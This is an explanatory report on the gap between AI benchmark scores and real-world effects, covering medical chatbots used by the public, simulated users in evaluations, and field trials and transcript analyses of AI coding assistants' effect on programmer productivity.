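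The researchers had planned for about 9,000 patients, enough to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. The results make a benefit that large unlikely. If the tool mainly prevents the most dangerous errors, the true reduction could be closer to the adjusted estimate of 23%, and a trial of about 40,000 patients could detect it.

The trial may also have underestimated the benefit because some control clinicians had probably used version 2 in the earlier rollout and may have kept the better habits they learned from it. The trial began four days after that rollout ended, at many of the same clinics and with a new random assignment. The Polish colonoscopy study raised the opposite concern, that doctors might perform worse without a tool they had become used to.

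Counting treatment failures within 14 days would miss some benefits. The officer who spoke to Michigan Public described a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, the cold might have cleared up within two weeks, and the visit would have counted as a success in a trial.

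Patients' behaviour can make good care look worse. In Korom and colleagues' study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medication sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medication. Some patients may have wanted a drug they did not need. If the tool discourages unnecessary prescriptions, more patients may come back dissatisfied.

The second reading seems more likely to me than no effect at all, but the evidence cannot settle it.

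The trial's central estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would mean 2,000 fewer failures, ranging from 5,200 fewer to 400 more. The language model costs about four cents per patient, or $16,000 a year, which is $8 for each failure prevented if the central estimate is right. Given these estimates, a clinic network could reasonably adopt the tool without waiting for a larger trial, although the $8 excludes the cost of building the software, training staff and persuading them to use it.

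## Chatbots that give medical advice to the public

At Penda's clinics, a trained clinician examined the patient, wrote the notes that the AI checked and decided what to do with its advice. People who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms have to describe the problem and judge the answer themselves. In a British experiment, three chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they were given a full description. People using the same chatbots named one in only about a third of cases, less often than people who used their usual sources. The chatbots' results on exam questions and with simulated patients did not predict this.

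### Ten scenarios and three chatbots

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right response to each on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a patient might reasonably consider. Each participant read a scenario, imagined having the symptoms, chose a response and named the conditions behind their choice.

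The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group completed 600 scenarios. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
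|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right response | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the right response | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so its success rate was at most about 48%. The groups did not differ detectably in how often they chose the right response, which was 43% of the time overall.

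The models therefore outperformed their users by about 60 percentage points at naming conditions but by only about 13 points at choosing a response. Choosing the right response arguably matters more, since a patient who goes to hospital in time doesn't need to know the name of the disease. Even someone who copied the model's choice of response every time would have been right in only 56% of cases.

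### Where the right answers were lost

The hospital alert at the start of the report read the patient's chart directly, so its output was t(x). A chatbot receives only the message m the user writes about x, so its output is t(m), and the user acts on hT(x, t(m)). Scoring the model on the full scenario assumes that the message contains everything relevant and that the user adopts the answer.

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message left out some of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the chatbot's replies could be.

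The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model built its answer around a single unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". Two people with the brain-bleed scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, but only the second person had written that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign. The first answer may therefore be another result of a missing symptom.

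The chatbots named a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, because of missing information and model errors. The loss was larger between the conversations and the participants' answers. At most about half of the participants whose chatbot named a relevant condition repeated it in their answer, and the share is lower if some participants thought of a relevant condition themselves.

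Participants were poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than someone picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. The scoring also penalised short lists, because one relevant condition was enough for an answer to count as correct. A participant who listed every condition the chatbot mentioned would have scored about 69%.

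People did not seem to notice that the chatbots weren't helping. Those who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend such models to friends and family for medical purposes.

### Exam questions and other static tests

Developers often cite exam results as evidence that a model is good at medicine. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the conditions in the ten scenarios from MedQA, a standard collection of medical licensing exam questions. Across ten scenarios, three models and two outcomes, they made 60 comparisons between a model's exam score and its users' results. The exam score was higher in 56 of them, and exam scores and user results were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly while its users scored below 20%. Noise may have hidden some of the correlation, since only six questions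 concerned tinnitus and a single answer moved that score by 17 points.

The writer of an exam question has already selected the relevant facts and stated them clearly, which a real patient would have to do when consulting a chatbot. Exam questions therefore don't test this stage, which *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the preformulation gap. The paper proposes testing whether a model asks the key questions first and corrects a patient's unsafe plans.

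Models can score worse in conversation even without a real user. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which 15 leading models did about 39% worse when they received the same instructions over several messages instead of one. Most of the decline came from the models becoming less reliable.

The software around a model can also affect its accuracy. Most testers send questions through an API, a connection meant for programmers, whereas the public uses a website or app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts both ways to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. That gap is small compared with the losses in Bean and colleagues' experiment, but ChatGPT's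 gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4.

### Would newer chatbots do better?

The three models in the British experiment date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users would benefit. StatsChat's *Medical chatbots* (2026) points out that the participants were only pretending to be patients. Someone in real pain can check where it hurts, and has more reason to read the answer carefully than a participant paid £2.25. These objections weaken the comparison between the models and their users, but they matter less for the comparison with the control group, which had the same scenarios and pay.

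A much larger study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), tested chatbots on people's own symptoms. From June 2025 to April 2026, it randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let users lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four interviewed users, asking either the questions doctors learn to ask or questions the model chose. All five listed possible diagnoses.

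About 9% of participants reported a diagnosis from a health professional, which the researchers compared with the top five diagnoses on the chatbot's list. The four interviewing versions averaged about 28% higher accuracy than the user-led one, which ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model. Asking standard medical questions and letting the model choose its own worked about equally well, with accuracies of 78% and 72%. So a chatbot can recover much of the information that people leave out by asking them questions.

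*SymptomAI* did not measure what users concluded or did, so it offers no evidence on the second loss. A list of five diagnoses might even make that loss worse, because the British participants struggled to choose among two or three.

Better evidence may come from China. Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* describes a randomised trial that compared people using the chatbot DeepSeek with people using a search engine. According to its registry entry, the trial finished in July 2025 with 6,360 participants, but no results seem to have been published yet.

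Language models can greatly help users with some medical training to diagnose illness. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model found the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. The result may not carry over to the public, because medical students are better able than most people to recognise which details matter and which suggestions make sense.

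### The dispute over emergency advice

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, on 7 January 2026. Less than seven weeks later, a team at Mount Sinai published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The team wrote 60 cases and gave the chatbot 16 versions of each. In 52% of responses to emergencies, the chatbot recommended something less urgent than the emergency department. In borderline cases, it tended to give less urgent advice if the message mentioned that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor.

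The prompts resembled exam questions, requiring the chatbot to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (emergency department now), using only the information in the message and without asking questions. OpenAI objected that people normally use the product in a conversation with follow-up questions. According to Digital Health Insights, the researchers replied that a system that fails on clear, complete descriptions is unlikely to do better with a real patient's incomplete ones.

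In March 2026, a team at Macquarie University in Australia argued that the exam format caused the errors. Five models scored 6.4 percentage points higher when they received messages in a patient's style and answered freely. On one asthma case, three of the models chose the emergency department in 0% to 24% of attempts when they had to answer with a letter, but in every attempt when they could use their own words. However, the team used its own cases and changed several features of the prompts at once.

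The team then repeated the test on the 60 original cases with six models, and the overall result reversed. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) now say in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the evidence does not support the general form of their earlier claim.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Answers in the accepted range | Emergencies rated too low |
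|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's style | One of four letters | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

The last column depends on only four cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Free-text answers often told the patient to see a doctor the same day and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. Two language models then had to convert this advice into one letter, and they usually chose C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours). About 60% of all free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient still had to check or report.

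The original 52% is similarly narrow, since it represents 33 of 64 responses to the same four cases, and 28 of the 33 were about asthma. A physician who reviewed some of the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots mishandle emergencies in general. But the models also underrated the urgency of the asthma case without test results in most attempts under every format, so the exam format cannot fully explain the low ratings. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

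Neither team tested what patients do after reading the advice. Advice such as "Get seen today, and go to the emergency department if your glucose is high" may be safe for someone who checks their glucose at once but dangerous for someone who waits until the evening. The British participants tended to underestimate how urgent their scenarios were, with or without a chatbot. John Mafi, a physician at UCLA Health, said developers should test such products in controlled trials before release (Advisory Board, 2026).

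### Replacing the patient with a language model

Testers can use a simulated user as a cheaper alternative to recruiting people. This is a language model that plays the person in a test conversation. The tester gives it a role, some facts and a goal, and software passes messages between it and the chatbot until the simulated user reaches a decision or a set limit. Some testers train a model on real users' messages. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues generated 48,540 conversations with simulated teenagers and adults for ImpactBench, which tests how chatbots affect people's wellbeing. That is far more than they could have collected from volunteers.

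Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o as the patient. They told it to use everyday language, keep messages short and not invent symptoms. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients chose the right response 57% of the time, compared with about 43% for people, and named a relevant condition 61% of the time, compared with about a third for people. Compared with the models alone, the simulated patients were about as accurate in choosing a response, but their accuracy in naming conditions fell roughly half as much as people's did.

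The simulated patients also varied far less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients made the right choice or all ten made the wrong one. Running ten conversations with the same model and instructions is more like interviewing one person ten times than interviewing ten people.

Bean and colleagues also tested whether simulated patients at least scored lower on the scenarios that people found hard. For each chatbot, they fitted a line relating people's scores to simulated patients' scores across the ten scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than another, people did too. The slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for choosing a response, and zero or slightly negative for naming conditions.

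Bean and colleagues call the first set of results weakly predictive, but a slope can be shallow even when the correlation is fairly strong, if people's scores vary less than the simulated ones. The reported margins of error imply correlations of about 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. These are very uncertain because there were only ten scenarios. The simulation may have partly predicted in which scenarios people would choose the wrong care, but it did not predict in which they would fail to name the condition.

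### Why simulated users are too easy to help

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that training language models to write clear, helpful messages makes them predictable and cooperative when they play users. A simulated user's instructions also contain all the facts of its case, so it can list them in its first message, whereas a real patient may not know that the timing of a headache matters.

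Some tests instruct the simulated user to follow the assistant's guidance. One is *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), in which an assistant guides a simulated person through household and workplace tasks. Like a replay of hospital alerts, this test assumes that people follow all the advice they get. The best assistant, Claude Fable 5.1, still completed only 41.7% of tasks. Real people would ignore some good instructions but also notice some bad ones, so this score could be too high or too low.

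Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the difference directly in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or a shop and a language model normally plays the customer. 451 people and 31 models played the customer in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent. The table compares the people with GPT-4o, the model that Bean and colleagues used to play the patient.

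| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and more, up to 77.8%, with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users. It completed fewer with four models trained specifically to imitate people or play roles, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following the task instructions. One of the four sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

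These success rates come from an automatic check of whether the agent left the company's database in the expected state. People who had played the customer thought that 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check were successful. Replacing the simulated customer with a real one therefore fixes only part of the test, because the check can still fail conversations that the customer considers successful.

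### Where simulations matched people

Some simulators came close to real customers when measured by the agent's success rate. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers. The gap for GPT-4o was 9.6 percentage points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points between different groups of people. GPT-5.1 was better at imitating how people react when something goes wrong, but its gap was 17.2 points. A simulator can write quite unlike a customer and still give a reasonable estimate of how often the agent succeeds.

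Simulators are hard to make more realistic, even when their faults are known. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, some features of its messages improved, but the gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. They cite more encouraging work from 2025 by Dou and colleagues, in which simulators given a profile of the user agreed better with human ratings. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users in coding and writing. Even all 24 combined left a large gap, but combining two with different habits came closer to real users than either did alone.

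Asking experts whether a simulated conversation looks real is a weak check, because some flaws are visible only across many conversations. For example, 15% of real customers' messages are polite, so one polite simulated message is plausible, but a simulation in which half the messages are polite is unrealistic. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) therefore compares whole collections of simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones. *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of mental-health chatbots, notes that clinicians may judge realism by their experience of talk therapy, although people write to chatbots much more directly than they talk in therapy.

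Simulated users are more dependable for finding faults than for estimating how often those faults will occur. *SIM-UT* (2026) built simulated patients from real conversations to test medical chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India. Adding rules to the prompts and changing the software around the model corrected unsafe behaviour, but the paper still recommends monitoring after launch because real conversations are longer and more varied. Testers can also make simulated patients difficult to talk to. In *VeriSim* (2026), three medical models scored 16 to 22 points lower when the patients communicated poorly.

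Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing several chatbots by running the full set of tasks with simulated users and a smaller set, including easy and hard tasks, with people. If the chatbots rank in the same order in both tests, the tester has some reason to trust the simulation for comparing chatbots.

### People with AI against the better of the two alone

The British result is an extreme case of a common pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two. It tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people, and better than either alone when people were better than the AI.

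A person working with an AI does better than the AI alone only if they can tell which of its answers to doubt, and the British participants were barely able to do this. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a person is right in half of the cases where they overrule it. If the person overrules 20 answers at random, they lose 18 right answers and gain only 10, so the total falls to 82. If they overrule only the AI's ten wrong answers, the total rises to 95.

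Doctors can have the same difficulty. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians benefited overall from a model's advice but also relied on it when it was wrong.

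Bean and colleagues' participants who used a chatbot did worse at naming conditions than the models alone and worse than people without a chatbot. But the model alone is not an option for someone at home, who still has to describe the symptoms and decide whether to go to hospital. A chatbot could do far worse with users than alone and still be worth using if people chose better care with it than with a search engine. The British experiment found no such advantage for models from 2024, and the Chinese trial makes the same comparison with a different chatbot and about five times as many people.

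## AI assistants for programmers

Programmers can judge an AI model's answer more easily than patients can, because they can run the code and see whether it works. Developers can also test models easily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that a model solves alone and software marks. In an experiment published in 2024, people generally worked faster with models that had higher benchmark scores, but their speed did not rise in proportion to the scores. In a field trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they thought it had saved them time. The tools have improved greatly since then, but their effect has become harder to measure, partly because many programmers no longer want to work without them.

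### Benchmark scores and working speed

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 people, most of them students, 35 minutes to complete as many short programming tasks as they could. Some worked unaided. The others had one of seven language models, either as autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types, or in a chat window. The models did not have access to the task, so programmers had to explain what they wanted, much as the British participants had to describe their symptoms.

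People working unaided took an average of 400 seconds per task. The table combines the autocomplete and chat versions of each model and lists the models in rough order of their benchmark scores.

| Model | Change in time per task | Autocomplete suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds more | 9% |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds less | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds less | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 60 seconds less | chat only |

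The least useful model also scored lowest on HumanEval, a benchmark of short algorithmic problems, but the differences in score were a poor guide to how much faster people worked. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than that of CodeLlama-7b, and people finished tasks 22.8% faster with it. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but people were only 8.3% faster with it. These estimates are rough because there were only about 30 people per version. The 8.3% could be anything from 11% slower to 25% faster, and only GPT-3.5's time saving over working unaided was statistically significant.

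The choice of tasks may explain part of the mismatch. AI reduced the time people spent on reorganising data by 26% and on editing existing code by 17%, but increased the time they spent on algorithmic problems by 11%. HumanEval consists of algorithmic problems, so it tested the models on the kind of work where they helped people least. A better model also saves little of the time people spend describing the task and reading the answer.

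Programmers' preferences did not match their performance. They worked faster with CodeLlama-34b than with CodeLlama-7b, but accepted fewer of its suggestions and rated it less helpful (3.3 out of 10, against 4.2). The difference in acceptance could be due to chance, but a company that relied on it would have chosen the wrong model. Accepted suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 were still in the code up to a minute later more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which made this measure a better guide to performance than acceptance.

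Testing a model alone can also make it look less useful than it is. In *HAI-Eval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) gave 45 programmers tasks with features such as vague requirements and poorly documented code. Models alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, programmers alone solved 18.9%, and programmers with AI solved 31.1%. We can infer little about ordinary programming from the size of this gain, because Luo and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost always failed and added tedious parts that are slow to do by hand.

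### A trial in which AI slowed people down

In early 2025, the nonprofit research institute METR ran a field trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks they planned to do on their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI, and the developers recorded how long it took. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

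The result applies to the tools of early 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public AI models are rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that this progress is getting harder to measure.

Even for early 2025, the size of the slowdown is uncertain. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis that allows for differences between populations of developers, puts the probability of a slowdown at 66% to 79%. The participants also knew their code well, so they may have had less to gain from AI than someone new to a project.

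After the trial, the developers overestimated AI's effect by an average of 40 percentage points, according to METR, which means they thought it had made them about 20% faster. Errors in the timing could not plausibly explain so large a gap. As in the British experiment with chatbots, people who used AI did not notice that it wasn't helping, so a company that asked its programmers whether the tool saved time would have got the wrong answer.

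### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

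The results suggest that AI had begun to save time, but METR considers them unreliable. Random assignment makes the two groups of tasks alike, but it does not correct for tasks that never enter the trial, and developers were keeping out some of the most important ones. Some people declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

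Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 5 hours each without AI and 4.5 hours with it, and the other two take 20 hours each without AI and 2 hours with it. AI would cut the total from 80 hours to 40, a saving of 50%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial compares 40 hours with 36 and measures a saving of 10%. METR thinks only a minority of tasks and developers were missing, which limits the bias, but a few missing tasks can still bias the result a lot if they are the ones where AI helps most.

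METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed, since it made giving up AI less worthwhile. But METR attributes most of the change to developers' higher expectations of the tools. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks on which they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the tasks that were slowest by hand, the measured average time without AI was too short, which again made AI look less useful.

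Recording time also became difficult, because developers often started an AI agent, which works through a task by itself, and did something else while they waited. If someone runs two agents for four hours, finishes two tasks and records four hours for each, the log shows eight hours of work instead of four. Developers in the trial did one task at a time, so the trial also left out much of the benefit of running several agents at once.

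METR concludes that developers were probably getting more help from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that the trial provides only very weak evidence of how much more. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing would stop them from withholding individual tasks from the trial, but it would deter even more of the people who rely on AI. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade them to take part.

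### Logs of AI use

Many AI coding tools save a transcript of each session, so researchers can collect data without asking anyone to give up AI. The transcripts show how people work with AI but not what they would have done without it, so the analyst has to estimate that. The hospital records at the start of the report have the opposite gap.

METR tried this with 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026 using Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. For each person and day, the analysis calculated

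time savings = (estimated time to do the same tasks without AI) ÷ (time spent with AI).

It measured the time with AI by counting every ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message. For the time without AI, a language model read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the same result, ignoring failed and abandoned work. If someone typed messages in 12 windows (two hours) and the model estimated eight hours without AI, the savings factor would be 4.

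The average factor ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 across staff members. The person with the highest factor also ran the most agents at once, at least 2.3 on average, compared with 1.5 or fewer for everyone else.

METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on how much more productive AI made its staff. The language model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of human estimates, but a check against 34 human estimates found them mostly too long. Staff may also do the work they specialise in faster than a general engineer would. If a programmer spends half an hour reading AI-written code without typing a message, that half hour may not be counted in the time with AI, which inflates the ratio.

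The transcripts also leave out work done without AI. A researcher who spends four hours coding at four times the usual speed and four hours in meetings does in eight hours what would once have taken 20, an overall speedup of 2.5 times.

The largest problem is that the ratio assumes people would have done the same tasks without AI. One staff member estimated how long eight pieces of work would have taken by hand, and 47% of the total was for work they would not otherwise have done.

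The research group Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 8% of the days they worked in the second quarter of 2026, Codex's 41 main contributors produced code that would have taken an engineer at least 24 hours without AI. The figure was about 1% in late 2025. This is strong evidence that contributors' output per day increased, although the three language models that made the estimates often disagreed by a factor of 2.5. It is weaker evidence of how much time AI saved, because without AI the contributors would have built less or built something simpler.

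### Why time savings overstate the value

Uplift is the change in output or speed that a tool brings to the people who use it. In a note from May 2026, METR distinguishes three ways to measure it:

- Uplift on old tasks is how many times longer the work people did before AI takes without AI than with it.
- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the work people choose to do once they have AI.
- Uplift in value is how many times more valuable a day's work is with AI, allowing for the change in tasks.

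Under certain assumptions,

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

METR gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day, writing documents and pull requests (proposed code changes that someone else reviews before merging). Without AI, each document or pull request takes an hour. With AI, a pull request takes half an hour, but a document still takes an hour. The engineer still spends four hours a day on documents and four on pull requests.

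| | Day's work without AI | Day's work with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 4 | 4 |
| Pull requests | 4 | 8 |
| Hours needed without AI | 8 | 12 |
| Hours needed with AI | 6 | 8 |

The uplift is 33% on old tasks (8 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.33) and 50% on new tasks (12 ÷ 8 = 1.5). The uplift in value depends on how well pull requests can substitute for documents. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, it rises by 41%, from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66.

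The inequality follows from the options the engineer rejects. With AI, the old day's work takes six hours, so in eight hours the engineer could do a third more of everything. The engineer prefers a different mix, so that mix must be worth at least a third more than the old day's work. Without AI, the new day's work would take 12 hours, so the engineer could do only two-thirds of it in eight. The engineer preferred the old day's four documents and four pull requests, so the old day must be worth at least two-thirds of the new one, which means the new day is worth at most 50% more than the old.

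*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the assumptions behind this argument. The engineer has a fixed number of hours, each type of task takes a fixed time, and doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. The engineer also chooses the most valuable mix of tasks, which requires knowing how much AI helps with each. That last assumption is doubtful, since the developers in the 2025 trial misjudged AI's effect by 40 points. METR acknowledges that such mistakes could reverse the order of the three measures.

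The gap between the measures widens as AI makes some tasks much faster. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the three uplifts in METR's example become 67%, 124% and 200%. METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it quick "Cadillac tasks". For example, a researcher spends seven hours on analysis and one hour getting AI to build a dashboard that would have taken 40 hours by hand. The day's work would have taken 47 hours without AI, so the researcher seems almost six times as productive. But if the dashboard is worth as much as an hour and a half of analysis, the day is worth only about 6% more than before.

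The transcripts measure uplift only on new tasks that people gave to AI, so their figures should be at the top of the range. Trials in which developers pick their own tasks probably fall in the middle, because developers choose tasks knowing that they may or may not have AI. Like a policy change in the Lucas critique, introducing the tool changes the behaviour that the analyst wants to hold constant.

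People's own estimates fit the inequality. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median answers to three questions about how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Both the speed and value estimates may be too high. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

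### Code that passes the tests

The models available during the 2025 trial could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The benchmark counts a problem as solved if the model's code passes a set of automated tests, but project maintainers require more than this before they accept a change.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models, along with human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one, and they approved only 68% of the human-written solutions. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%.

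Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI code that passed the automated tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by the benchmark. Some rejected code was badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the program or did not fix the problem. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that the newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could handle tasks of about 50 minutes when judged by the benchmark but only about 8 minutes when judged by maintainers. These two figures are less certain than the gap in scores because they rely on extrapolation.

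Like the hospital alert's flag rate, the benchmark score measures the quality of the output before anyone decides whether to use it. Maintainers' approval is closer to adherence, but it also leaves out part of the user response. Each model here had one attempt, whereas in ordinary work a developer can ask the AI to fix a rejected change, so half of the code failing review does not mean that half of the effort is wasted. METR suggests that the gap between benchmark scores and maintainers' approval makes the slowdown in its 2025 trial slightly less surprising, since benchmarks do not count the time developers spend checking and repairing code that looks finished.

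These models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones are much stronger, but their benchmark scores may still overstate how ready their work is to use. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two that score highest on its index of AI capabilities.

### More code, but not much more software

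Code review also limits how much a whole company gains from AI coding tools. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, comparing those that adopted the tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted AI agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. But the firms did not complete detectably more tasks or projects, and the results rule out an increase of more than 12%.

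Chen and Stratton trace this to reviewers. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back more of the code for revision. Suppose a team writes 20 changes a week and its reviewers can handle 22. With AI, the team writes 25, but each review takes 10% longer, so the reviewers can handle only 20. Every programmer is faster, but the team still delivers only 20 changes a week. A trial that times individual programmers would miss this, because the reviewers who slow the team down may never have used the tool.

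A study by three economists at MIT and the Wharton School covers 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026. According to Huxiu's *MIT与沃顿研究* (2026), it found that agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but releases of new software versions by only 20%. The increases in code are much larger than in Chen and Stratton's study, probably in part because that study compared whole firms, including programmers who hardly use the tools. Both studies found that counting code greatly overstates the gain in finished software.

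Huxiu reports that the number of new apps grew faster from mid-2025, but people's total use of newly released apps did not increase, so more releases do not necessarily mean more useful software.

### Comparing two models instead of AI with no AI

Where people refuse to work without AI, researchers can still compare a newer model with an older one. In June 2026, developers using Claude Code lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model for 19 days and had to use models with lower benchmark scores. Yining Hua of Harvard used this interruption and five model upgrades to test whether a better model leads to more finished work. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reports no visible increase in the amount of work developers kept, although the newer models scored 5 to 18 points higher on benchmarks. The share of pull requests that failed automated checks also hardly changed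 after the upgrades, rising 0.3 percentage points (range: a 1.4-point decrease to a 2.0-point increase).

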